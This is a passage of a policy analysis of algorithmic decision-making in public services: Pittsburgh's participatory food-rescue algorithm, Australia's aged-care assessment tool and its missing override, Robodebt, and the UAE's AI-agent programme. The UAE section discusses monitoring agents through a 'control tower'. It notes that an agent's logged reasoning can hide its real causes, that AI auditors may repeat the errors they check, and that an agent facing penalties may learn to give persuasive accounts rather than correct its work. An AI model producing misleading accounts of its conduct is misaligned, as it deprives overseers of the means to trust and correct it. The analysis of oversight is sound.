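The Pittsburgh participants differed considerably from the people who eat the donated food, and none were clients of a pantry or shelter. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had a degree. Their average household income was $65,700.

Lee and colleagues give three reasons for not recruiting clients: clients usually don't know how the food reached them, the charity had no contact details for them, and staff of the recipient organisations could speak on their behalf. The last reason is the weakest because staff and clients may have different priorities. A pantry manager wants a regular supply that her volunteers can unload, while her clients may care more about whether there is any meat or whether the pantry opens after work. They can tell researchers this without understanding how food is dispatched. The researchers planned to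 recruit clients and more people from minorities for the next version.

Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) go further in *Envisioning Communities*, arguing that the community a system affects should define what counts as social good and be a partner throughout. They propose judging a project by whether it expands what people, especially the worst off, are actually able to do and be, rather than by its total benefit. The Pittsburgh simulation can't show whether the project meets that test, because it measured how evenly food reached organisations, not whether anybody ate better.

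Taking part is also work, for which the researchers offered $10 an hour. The four main sessions lasted roughly an hour each, so a participant who finished them all would have earned a little over $40. Many also answered another 50 to 100 questions in their own time. The staff could do this as part of their jobs, but a pantry client with two jobs and no car would need childcare and a bus fare, so low pay also affects who takes part. Higher pay would make participation more expensive, and Lee and colleagues accept that participation isn't always worth the expense. If everyone agreed that the only goal was to save drivers' time, the charity could design the algorithm itself.

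### What the questions leave out

Even if the right people take part, a question about two options can't capture a wish about the whole pattern of decisions, as Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Suppose a volunteer wants every neighbourhood to get its fair share over a month. Whether today's bread should go to the shelter or the pantry then depends on where the other donations went. The question doesn't include that information, so she has to guess, and the program records her guesses as a preference for shelters. In their model, some priorities of this kind don't show up in her answers at all, however many questions she answers.

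The Pittsburgh team reduced this problem by including each organisation's recent donations among the factors. That covers an organisation's own history, but not what its neighbours have received. Flanigan and Si also criticise questions that force people to choose when they can't decide. In their simulations, the program needed considerably fewer questions to learn what people wanted if they could say they were undecided. They also suggest asking people directly about their priorities, which is close to what the shelter director wanted to do.

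A participant may also dislike every option. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) use San Francisco's school assignment system to argue that adding up individual preferences is not enough for democratic control. Families can rank the schools, but they can't use the ranking to say that the city should have more good ones. Similarly, a pantry manager in Pittsburgh could use her model to say how much distance should matter, but not that the charity should rent a van.

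### Taking part in a settled plan

The harshest criticism of participation is that it mainly makes people accept what an organisation has already decided. Some critics call this "participation washing". *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026), a review of research on participatory AI, reports that most efforts end up performative, with organisations asking people about details after making the main decisions elsewhere.

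Every participant in the Pittsburgh study said that the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups had increased their trust in it and in the algorithm. Eight felt more sympathy for the charity, and some planned to do more for it. These changes came before the algorithm had allocated any food, so a charity that wanted only goodwill could have run the same sessions and discarded the models.

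The best reply is that the study produced two discoveries that a public relations exercise would be unlikely to produce. The researchers showed everyone the average model for each group, so the volunteer who cared about poverty could see that staff did not share her priorities, and she trusted the charity less. One staff member learned that volunteers minded long drives less than she had assumed. Whether participation is more than public relations depends on whether participants see something they can use against the organiser, and whether anyone must later show what became of their advice. Nobody in Pittsburgh seems to have had that duty, and the reporting standard in *Whose Good, Whose Place?* wouldn't have imposed it on a charity that replaced the algorithm four years later.

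Amsterdam's council protected itself by withdrawing. Its letter prevented the city from claiming that welfare recipients supported Smart Check, but the withdrawal also meant that nobody from the council took part in the rest of the project, including the pilot.

### Projects that stop before anyone can use them

Most partnerships don't get as far as the ones in Pittsburgh and Amsterdam. In *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from charities, international organisations and government services about 14 AI projects they had worked on with universities, companies or fellowship programmes. Many interviewees had expected a working product, but only two of the projects had been deployed.

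Some of the 14 were still going on at the time of the interviews, so the final number may be higher, and a sample this small can't give a rate for the whole field. Stopping can be the right decision, as it was in Amsterdam, but the interviewees described a different problem. They had contributed ideas, data and a lot of labour, and then funders and technical teams put their own priorities ahead of the interviewees' goals. A researcher can still publish a paper about a prototype, while the charity is left with a prototype nobody maintains and staff who are behind on their other work. Yet many of the interviewees still believed in the projects' potential, which may be one reason the pattern continues.

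They asked for technical teams to involve them while the idea was still forming and to share leadership with them. Often even that would be too late, because the funder has already required a solution that involves AI. For *Funding AI for Good*, Lin and colleagues read 35 funding calls and grant announcements, worth about $410 million in total, from 23 funders. The documents often defined success by technical products, and some treated the benefits of AI as certain. With a few exceptions, the funders expected applicants only to consult communities, usually late in the project, when the scope could no longer change.

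The study covers what funders wrote, not what grantees did, and a good team can do better than its funding call requires. But the call determines who applies. A food pantry that needs a second van has no reason to apply for funding that covers only machine learning, unless a researcher is willing to frame its delivery needs as a routing problem.

The researchers recommend that funders pay for the time it takes to build relationships, for training in working with communities, and for maintenance after launch. A funder could also pay for six months of discussion before anyone proposes a system, and let the community spend the rest of the grant on something else if it decides against one.

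## Australia's aged-care funding algorithm

Since November 2025, software rather than a professional assessor has determined how much the Australian government will pay towards each older person's care at home and how urgently the person should get it. An assessor still interviews the person but may not change either result. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, a dispatcher can ignore the algorithm's ranking, and in Amsterdam investigators would have reached their own view of each application.

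In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably. His office investigates complaints about the federal government and can recommend changes but not order them.

### From the interview to the funding level

The Support at Home programme pays for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening, so that fewer older people have to move into a nursing home. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire about physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. One algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, which range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Another algorithm assigns a priority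 category, which affects how long the person waits. The French news site SocialMag explains that the assessor can still draw up a support plan and approve certain services, but only within the limits set by the software.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as a "rules-based algorithm", and Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department insists it involves neither AI nor machine learning. The tool is not an AI agent, since it makes no plans and takes no actions of its own. But the department has delegated a final decision to it, so the person who has met the applicant has no power over the outcome, and only officials who have never met her do. An AI agent could create the same problem.

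Assessors used the questionnaire before its results became binding. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Annual Report* (2026) lists the national rollout among its achievements between July 2024 and June 2025. According to Aged Care Guide, which covers the sector, it emerged at a Senate hearing that nobody had consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override, or trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* says that three days before the launch, the department warned the aged care minister, Sam Rae, that assessors would be unable to overrule the result. This is a campaigner's account of government emails, but if it is accurate, the minister was told about the restriction before the system launched.

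Experts set the levels by estimating how much support a person would need, using only that person's answers, and experts can disagree about such estimates. Ideally, the designers would have recorded what care a large number of older people needed, then checked whether those who received it did well. The Hindustan Times article says there is no public evidence that anyone did this.

The questionnaire also combines 11 established tests, each with its own error rate. If each test gave a wrong score 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, 43% of applicants would have at least one wrong score. Many of those errors might be too small to change an applicant's level, but no published study shows how many are.

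### The argument for consistency

The department says that aged-care funding is limited and that standard assessments let it allocate support consistently and fairly. This argument is stronger than most critics acknowledge, because assessors have different employers, training and habits. In December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts to the organisations that carry out the assessments. Suppose two widowers have the same bad hip and early dementia. If assessors chose the funding level, one man might get thousands of dollars a year more because his assessor was more generous.

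Overrides could bring that problem back. People with a relative to argue for them would probably get overrides more often than people with nobody to speak for them. Assessors see the applicant but not the others waiting for help, so most overrides would probably raise the applicant's funding level. If assessors raised one result in ten by a single level, at an average extra cost of about A$9,600 a year each, the total would be about A$96 million a year for every 100,000 people assessed. That would fund nearly 9,000 people at the lowest level. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for help already approved for them, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC news story.

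The strength of this argument depends on what is scarce. Head Topics also reports that an MP said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and that an industry body claimed providers could have served another 30,000 people. Rae blamed the underspending on providers' limited capacity. If he is right, care workers are scarce, and giving one person a higher level may still take hours of help from another. If the industry body is right, the government has much less reason to keep anyone at a level that an assessor thinks is too low.

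A consistent formula can also be inaccurate, for example by underrating dementia in everyone. The Hindustan Times article warns that the algorithm may systematically give people less than experts would, by underestimating cognitive, safety and complex care needs. Its consistency also depends on the answers it receives. Two assessors may describe the same fall differently, and one who expects a low result may exaggerate the answers to avoid it. An override with written reasons would at least leave a record of why the result was changed.

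The article recommends using the algorithm as a guide, letting assessors depart from it when circumstances warrant, and improving it with the resulting data. This would address much of the government's concern, because the department could see which assessors override the algorithm most often and ask them why. The department would also have a record of where experienced assessors think the formula goes wrong. The government gave up that record when it removed the override and made the formula binding.

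### What the Ombudsman found

When critics questioned the tool, the department cited 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. Anderson found that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also concluded that government information gave the impression that this work covered the current model, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises the Guardian's coverage. There had been no meaningful consultation on that model. Trials of the questions can show whether people understand them, but they can't show what happens when nobody can correct the result.

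He also found that the public information didn't adequately explain how the tool turns answers into results, and called it a "technological black box". People usually apply that phrase to machine-learning systems, which even their developers may struggle to explain, but this tool uses fixed rules that the department could have published on the first day. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, 11 months after the launch. Anderson welcomed the release but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce an assessment.

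SocialMag reports that the department also made too little use of complaints to detect faults. It didn't enforce the quality-control terms of assessment providers' contracts or verify that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications.

Those last two failures weaken the department's defence. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* accuses the department of forbidding assessors to correct the tool's mistakes and then holding them responsible. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the pilots she described had some control over the aircraft. The department is right that a wrong answer can produce a wrong level. But it pays the assessors' employers and failed to check the assessors' qualifications, so it would bear much of the blame for wrong answers.

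Orange City Life, a local news outlet, reports that in Anderson's view, officials had not understood important parts of the legal framework they had created, and perhaps still didn't. If officials are unsure what they may change, an applicant can't easily find out.

He made ten recommendations. The main one is to change the law so that people with delegated authority over assessments can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also called for clearer explanations of how to seek review, stronger audits, an independent clinical evaluation and a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

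The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports that many of the outcomes Anderson heard about were inappropriate, but complaints alone can't show how common errors are. Anderson's findings about explanation, oversight and the missing override would hold whether the tool misjudged one applicant in 100 or one in five, but the number of people harmed would be very different.

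### What an error of one level costs

According to the Hindustan Times article, neighbouring levels differ by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The average gap over the seven steps from the lowest level to the highest is (78,106 − 10,731) ÷ 7, or A$9,625. The table shows what a person loses if the algorithm places her one level too low, assuming for illustration that an hour of help costs A$100.

| | Smallest gap | Average gap | Largest gap |
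|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per year | A$5,300 | A$9,625 | A$20,000 |
| Loss per week | A$102 | A$185 | A$385 |
| Hours of help lost per week | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Loss over 14 months | A$6,200 | A$11,200 | A$23,300 |

The last row covers the fourteen months from the launch in November 2025 to January 2027, when the government expects to open a new review route. Someone who started on the wrong level at the launch and had to wait for that route would lose these amounts, unless the correction were backdated.

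Among people placed one level too low, those who should be on level 2 lose the least money, but it is a third of the funding they should receive. Those who should be on level 8 lose the most money, about a quarter of their funding.

An error that gives someone too much funding costs the government the same amount, and that person has little reason to report it. Complaints therefore come mostly from people who received too little, which is another reason they are a poor measure of the algorithm's accuracy.

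A mistake about priority can do more harm than a mistake about the level. SocialMag describes a complaint in Anderson's report from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. A later payment can't restore the months in which she could still have walked with help. A person who receives nothing during a ten-month wait misses about A$8,900 of care at the lowest level and about A$65,000 at the highest.

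Some applicants die before anyone can correct a mistake. SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* (2026) describes a man whom the system rated a low priority before he died. Head Topics reports that more than 6,400 older people died while waiting for their Support at Home funding. A review that takes months is therefore a weak remedy for this group. The number of deaths doesn't measure the harm done by the algorithm, because many applicants are very old or ill and the algorithm isn't the only cause of the queue.

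### Getting a result changed

Older people or their families can ask for a review. About 800 had done so by the time the Ombudsman was investigating, according to the Hindustan Times article. That is roughly one request for every 100 assessments, if assessors kept up the previous year's pace. The low rate doesn't necessarily mean that most people were satisfied, because applicants often don't know the specific reasoning behind their score and the process can be cumbersome and stressful, according to the article. Requests for information and support from the Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps people with such complaints, rose by 50%.

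Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| Result varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |
| Result affirmed | 92 | 17% |

Reviewers changed 132 (59%) of the 224 results that they either affirmed or altered. This rate can't be applied to all assessments, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review, but it is too high for the department to dismiss complaints. Withdrawn requests are harder to interpret, because some people may have obtained a new assessment and others may have given up or died.

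Political pressure slowly produced more routes to accountability. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked Rae, the Aged Care Minister, in February whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". The Ombudsman announced his investigation in April, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and accessible reviews. In June, the government quietly began its own rapid review, SBS News reported.

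In July the government announced that assessors could refer results to the department if they considered them wrong. Anderson doubted that this was enough. On 16 October, ten days before his report appeared, the government announced another route, this one for people in exceptional circumstances. It expects to open that route in January 2027.

A referral is better than nothing, because it gives an assessor a way to challenge the result. But the department that chose the algorithm and removed the override still makes the final decision. A referral also takes time, which an override during the home visit would not. And "exceptional circumstances" poorly describes the error most likely to go unnoticed, which is placing an ordinary person one level too low.

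Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, wants to restore assessors' power to change the tool's results. Her bill would let them do so when their clinical judgement indicates that a result is inaccurate (HelloCare, 2026). It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used and allow anyone assessed since November 2025 to seek reassessment. According to the petition, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house.

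In November 2026 a Senate committee's interim report also recommended changing the law immediately to allow overrides, among 19 recommendations. Labor senators, whose party is in government, said they would wait for the final report before commenting. The committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027. The government has commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, and expects to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

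A parliamentary committee took up the Ombudsman's main concern within weeks, as Bovens would want. But the committee can't force the government to accept its recommendations either, and a year after the launch, assessors still couldn't override the tool.

### Robodebt and the cancelled payments

Critics often compare the tool to Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of Australians of owing the government money. Ruston has made the comparison, although her own Coalition was in power when the scheme ran, and so has Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel.

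Robodebt relied on income averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The scheme spread her annual income of A$20,800 evenly over 26 fortnights and treated her as earning A$800 in each, including those in which she had earned nothing. It then demanded that she repay the benefits she had supposedly received by mistake.

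The comparison with Robodebt is only partly right. As Healthed points out, Robodebt sent debt notices without human involvement in individual cases, whereas an assessor still interviews each aged-care applicant. Robodebt also took money from people based on a calculation that could easily be false, while the aged-care tool allocates new funding based on a judgement about need, which is harder to prove wrong. Healthed sees a closer parallel in planned changes to disability insurance assessments.

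The stronger similarity is in how officials behaved. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses on Robodebt. In the preface to its findings, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner calls income averaging "patently unreliable" but says she was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public interest.

The commission recommended that people subject to automated decisions should have a clear way to seek a review, a plain-language explanation and public access to the rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Anderson found that the health department had followed neither recommendation. The department almost certainly knew of the commission's work. Emails released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet show that senior officials circulated a summary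 of the report on the day it came out in July 2023.

The people Robodebt harmed eventually got some redress. The government refunded the money it had wrongly collected, settled a class action for A$112 million and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. Consequences for individuals took longer. The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose report, *Operation Myrtleford*, appeared in March 2026, more than six years after the government stopped using income averaging.

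A less famous case has more to do with overrides. Australians on unemployment benefits must meet obligations such as applying for jobs, and a largely automated system can stop their payments if they don't. In 2022 Parliament changed the law to give officials discretion over whether to cancel a payment. But nobody added that step to the software, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, so it kept cancelling payments automatically when it recorded a missed obligation, without officials considering whether it should.

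The error arose partly from an assumption that the team drafting the law knew how the software worked. It began in April 2022 and went unnoticed for 17 months, until outside lawyers found it while advising the employment department on something else. The department then took almost ten more months to pause the cancellations.

Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports 964 unlawful cancellations, while Brookes writes in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that more than 1,000 job seekers lost payments. Anderson, who also investigated this case, thought the effect on vulnerable people might have been "catastrophic". According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, his investigation began in February 2025, seven months after the pause.

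These people knew at once that their money had stopped, but the legal error still came to light only by accident. An older person who gets level 4 instead of level 5 has much less evidence of a mistake, because she has never seen what level 5 would have provided. The audits that Anderson recommends don't depend on her suspecting one, so they are probably as important as the right to a review.

The job-seeker case is also a warning to supporters of Ruston's bill, because the law there gave officials a choice that the software left out. In aged care, the law prevents assessors from changing a result. If Parliament restores the override, the department will also have to build it into the tool, tell assessors they can use it, and check whether any do.

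## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of government on AI agents

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants software that works out which steps to take and then takes them, unlike Australia's aged-care tool, which applies fixed rules to an assessor's answers. On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors and services would move to AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years, according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026) from WAM, the state news agency. Most public information about the programme comes from WAM or from local newspapers reporting what officials said.

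### What the government has announced and what it runs

Khaleej Times' *'UAE Government 4.0'* (2026) reports that on 18 May the Cabinet approved a framework for the project and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees. Each ministry and federal body must form a team, led by its minister or head, to carry out the change.

The government launched its first four agents two days later. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), the procurement agent supports purchasing teams, the tax agent helps verify data for audits, the customer service agent finds information for staff who deal with the public, and the fourth manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults. As described, they mostly help employees, and the article mentions no decision that any of them makes about a member of the public.

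In November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and the launch of FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies can build, run and exchange agents (WAM, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). Two days later, 17 partners joined FedAI and will supply AI tools through it, according to *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (The National, 2026). *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) gives the number of partners but not their names. Nine companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Accenture, signed up separately to train staff (WAM, *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships*, 2026).

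| Part of the programme | What officials have announced | Evidence that it operates |
|---|---|---|
| First four agents | Launched in May | Described at launch, without results |
| "Control tower" that logs agents' actions | Every federal agent must connect to it | A minister said in October that it exists |
| FedAI | Launch approved in November | Officials were discussing how to connect ministries in October |
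| Mira, an assistant for dealing with the government | Available to the public from March 2027 | Not yet open |

The wider rollout had barely begun by autumn. By September, ministries had submitted projects for launch "in the coming phase", according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). In October, the council again scheduled the phased rollout of agents for the next phase (WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews progress on FedAI* (2026)).

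The best examples of completed public transactions come from individual emirates, which run many services themselves. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that Ajman has used an agent to renew a trade licence and that an Abu Dhabi platform automatically renews some licences and medical appointments. Its federal examples are mainly a framework, a training programme, the announced assistants, a design guide and a test laboratory.

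Whether the government reaches 50% will depend on what it counts. The April announcement promised autonomous decisions, but the November strategy aims for "models supported by Agentic AI". The official Arabic term translates as "assistive AI". Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if the figure includes services that AI only assists.

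A count of autonomous services can rise quickly. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it made 16 of its 21 services (76%) autonomous in under 90 days. Thirteen of the 16 are supported by a shared system for reconciling payments. Without them, the figure would be three of 21, or 14%.

### Ministers who are measured on speed

The federal government's leaders set the goal and gave ministers a personal interest in reaching it. Sheikh Mohammed said performance across government would be measured by "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. A minister who delays an agent because it keeps misreading documents may do better on quality but will do worse on speed, which is much easier to measure.

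The ministers' own teams also set targets and choose the indicators for evaluating the change, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. A national task force oversees the project and the rollout is supposed to depend on continuous assessment, which limits the teams' discretion. But the teams will still look better if the indicators they choose show success.

The November strategy aims to halve the time government operations take and to improve "the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%". WAM's account gives no baseline for either target. If a ministry now gets 90 decisions in 100 right, it can't get 90% more right. The target might mean cutting errors from ten to one in every 100 decisions, but checking that would require someone to find the errors, and a wrongly rejected application looks like finished work until the applicant objects.

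Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described a better aim to a panel in Dubai on 14 October. He said the main test was whether AI improved people's lives, and that savings could not justify harming them, according to *عمر العلماء* (2026), a report in the Arabic daily Emarat Al Youm. None of the strategy's targets that WAM lists measures this directly.

### Who decided that 70% of services can tolerate mistakes

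At the same panel, Al Olama said officials had mapped all government services and found "some sort of tolerance" for AI in about 70% of them. He said the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%, so the government was "not even looking at them" (Gulf News, *Every federal AI agent will be monitored*). If the 50% target counts services the same way, the government must move five of every seven services in the 70% group to AI agents to reach it.

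Al Olama said the government chose 50% because of the mapping. But it announced that target in April, and surveying and assessing services was part of the first phase. Ministers discussed the results of that phase in September. Officials may have done an earlier survey that they didn't publicise. Otherwise, the target came first, and officials then had to use the survey to find enough services to meet it.

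Officials made the judgement, and published accounts of the panel don't mention any role for residents in it. The accounts also don't list the services in each group, so a resident can't use them to check whether officials consider her kind of application safe to get wrong, let alone argue that they are mistaken. Most people who live in the UAE are foreign nationals who can't vote there, so they aren't among the voters with whom Bovens's chain of delegation begins.

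Al Olama set a limit on the mapping, calling an agent's effect on a person's livelihood a "red line". Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) reports that he gave passport renewal as an example of a low-risk task, and that the rule applies "especially at this point", while nobody knows the technology's true capabilities. If ministries follow the rule, it would keep agents away from decisions like those behind Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

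It is hard to tell which decisions count as affecting someone's livelihood. Mira will initially concentrate on work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Of these, work permits bear most directly on livelihood. Mira could stay within the limit by preparing applications and leaving the decisions to officials. But if an agent closes a hotel cook's renewal as incomplete before any official sees it, he may lose his job even though the agent made no formal decision about his permit.

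### What the control tower records

Al Olama described the control tower as a system that every federal agent must connect to. It logs each action and each "specific thought", and AI systems and people continuously audit the record to check that agents stay within their authority. An invented log for the cook might look like this.

| Time | Action | Stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Searched for the employer's October payroll filing | Renewal requires proof of current employment |
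| 09:14:05 | Found no filing | The application is incomplete |
| 09:14:06 | Closed the application and notified the applicant | Officials receive only complete applications |

The log is more detailed than what most human clerks leave behind. It shows which record the agent searched for, what the agent found and that it closed the case four seconds later. If the ministry later claimed that an official had considered the application, the log would disprove this.

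But the log can't show that the employer failed to file. The document might be in another database under the hotel's former name, and if the agent never searched there, the log has no entry for that search.

The log also cannot show that the stated reasons are the real ones. An agent built on a language model produces its reasoning as text, much as it produces the notice to the cook, and that text can leave out something that affected the result. For example, the agent might close more applications when the supporting letters are in Urdu. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computer Weekly that bias was a particular concern in a population as multilingual as the UAE's. Reading the agent's explanations would not be enough to detect such bias, but an auditor could use the original inputs preserved in the log to rerun 1,000 old applications, changing only the language of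 the letters, and count how many results differed.

The record also has to be trustworthy. Evin McMullen, who runs the digital identity company AmanTrue, calls the control tower "a serious step" but wants three additions. McMullen's *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* proposes an identity that ties each agent to a responsible person or institution, permissions that the government can withdraw everywhere at once, and a record signed at every step. An auditor should be able to verify the signatures without relying on the agent or its supplier. McMullen's company stands to gain from such requirements, but they are sensible. Without verifiable signatures, whoever controls the log could change it after a complaint.

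People can read only a small part of such a record. Government bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). If agents handled half of them and each took two minutes to check, checking them all would take about 3,000 full-time staff. Checking a random 1% would take about 30, which the government could afford.

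A sample of that size would work well for finding common faults. A mistake that affected one transaction in 1,000 would appear about 1,500 times in it. A mistake that affected only 100 people, such as those whose employer had changed its name, would appear about once, and the auditor might not recognise it. The AI auditors could read everything, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes. An auditing agent might therefore accept the missing filing for the same reason the first agent did.

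### From a record to an account

Cranefield and Oren trace accountability to two ancient practices. Auditors checked the books of a steward who managed somebody else's estate, using clear standards of accuracy. In Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence, and those who failed could face trial. The control tower supports only the first practice. Like the steward's books, it lets an auditor check whether an agent exceeded its authority, but somebody in government still has to defend giving an agent the authority to close applications.

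The control tower keeps the government informed, but accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a forum. The cook would need somebody outside the ministry who could obtain the log, ask why a missing filing closes a case and order the ministry to reopen the case. Al Olama spoke of audits by AI systems and people, but it is unclear from accounts of the panel whether a court, an independent body or an applicant may read the log.

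They also disagree about who said that the institution that deployed the agent is responsible if something harms a citizen. Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying it, while WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) gives almost the same words to another panellist, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy. If WAM is right, the panel's clearest statement of responsibility came from a minister with no power over the UAE's agents.

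### Agents that take part in accountability

Cranefield and Oren propose that agents do more than leave a record. An agent would work out who it owed an account to, keep the information it might need, explain its conduct when asked and change its methods afterwards. It could also demand accounts from other agents.

The cook's case might then go differently. An agent acting for him requests the reason his application was closed. The permit agent identifies the missing October filing, and the cook's agent sends the employer's receipt, issued under the hotel's old name. The permit agent reopens the case and reports the cause of the error to its supervisor, who tells it to search former company names in future. The correction would also help people with the same problem who never complained.

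This would be a big improvement on a log that nobody opens, but Cranefield and Oren present a research agenda, not a working system. The permit agent's account could also be as unreliable as its logged reasoning.

Sanctions are harder to apply to software. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which others can penalise it. That works only if its designers have made it respond to penalties. Even then, an agent that tries to avoid penalties may learn to give persuasive accounts instead of correcting its work. Removing the agent's permissions would protect the public, but it would not punish the official who set the deadline or compensate the cook.

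They also set aside one of the purposes Bovens gives for accountability, preventing concentrations of power, because they consider it less relevant to groups of software agents than to human society. That purpose is probably the most relevant one for a network that a single government owns and uses for half of its work. If the permit agent and the auditing agent both take orders from the Cabinet, they can question each other without limiting what the Cabinet may do.

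### The case for agents and the case against

The agents' supporters promise quicker decisions, fewer forms and equal treatment. Karan Gupta of the consultancy EY-Parthenon says in Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026) that agents can work around the clock, apply policy consistently and complete a visa renewal in one session. Most of the experts in that article work for companies that sell such technology or advise on it. Their argument is still good, because a cook who loses a morning's pay standing in a queue bears a cost that the ministry never records.

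Under the government's guide for agent-run services, ministries should not ask for information that the government already has, and should explain the steps and get the customer's approval before acting, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). Customers should be able to object or make corrections, and an employee who takes over a difficult case should receive the full history. These are good principles, but the guide is not evidence that services follow them.

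The new laboratory could reject a service, since it tests services with customers and assesses them before launch. But WAM's *حكومة الإمارات تطلق مختبر تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد في الخدمات الحكومية* lists speeding up services' readiness for launch among the laboratory's aims. The laboratory belongs to the project's national committee. The committee's chairman, Mohammad Al Gergawi, also leads the task force that must meet the two-year deadline, so the laboratory would find it harder to reject a service than an independent one would.

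Al Olama also argues that governments slow to adopt agents face "a widening capability gap", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026). This gives governments a reason to hurry, but residents who get their permits on time have little reason to care how their government ranks against others.

The plan's most forceful critics are Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister. In April they called it "reckless." They argue that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an agent's can harm thousands before anybody notices. Because an agent's decisions build on one another, the cause may also be impossible to trace by the time the harm appears. People with little time, money or command of the language are then left to prove that the system is wrong.

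Their first argument is right about speed, though a clerk who misunderstands a rule can also repeat the mistake for years. Suppose an agent handles 400 renewals a day and wrongly closes 2% of them. It would harm 400 people in ten working weeks, but only 40 if auditors found the fault after one week. A good log would also let them find and reopen every affected case, which is rarely possible when many clerks each make their own mistakes.

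The control tower partly addresses the second argument. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh wrote six months before Al Olama described the tower, and their evidence comes from simpler systems. These include Robodebt and an algorithm that Arkansas used to set levels of home care, which even its creators couldn't fully explain. Those cases show how governments treat people after automating a decision, but they are weaker evidence about whether people could trace the causes of a decision made by an agent whose actions are logged.

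The third argument is the strongest. Under the design guide, the cook may correct his application, but he still has to find out that the government looked under the wrong company name. The government could take on this burden itself by asking an official about any unexplained gap in its records instead of closing the case.

### Human review at the end of the chain

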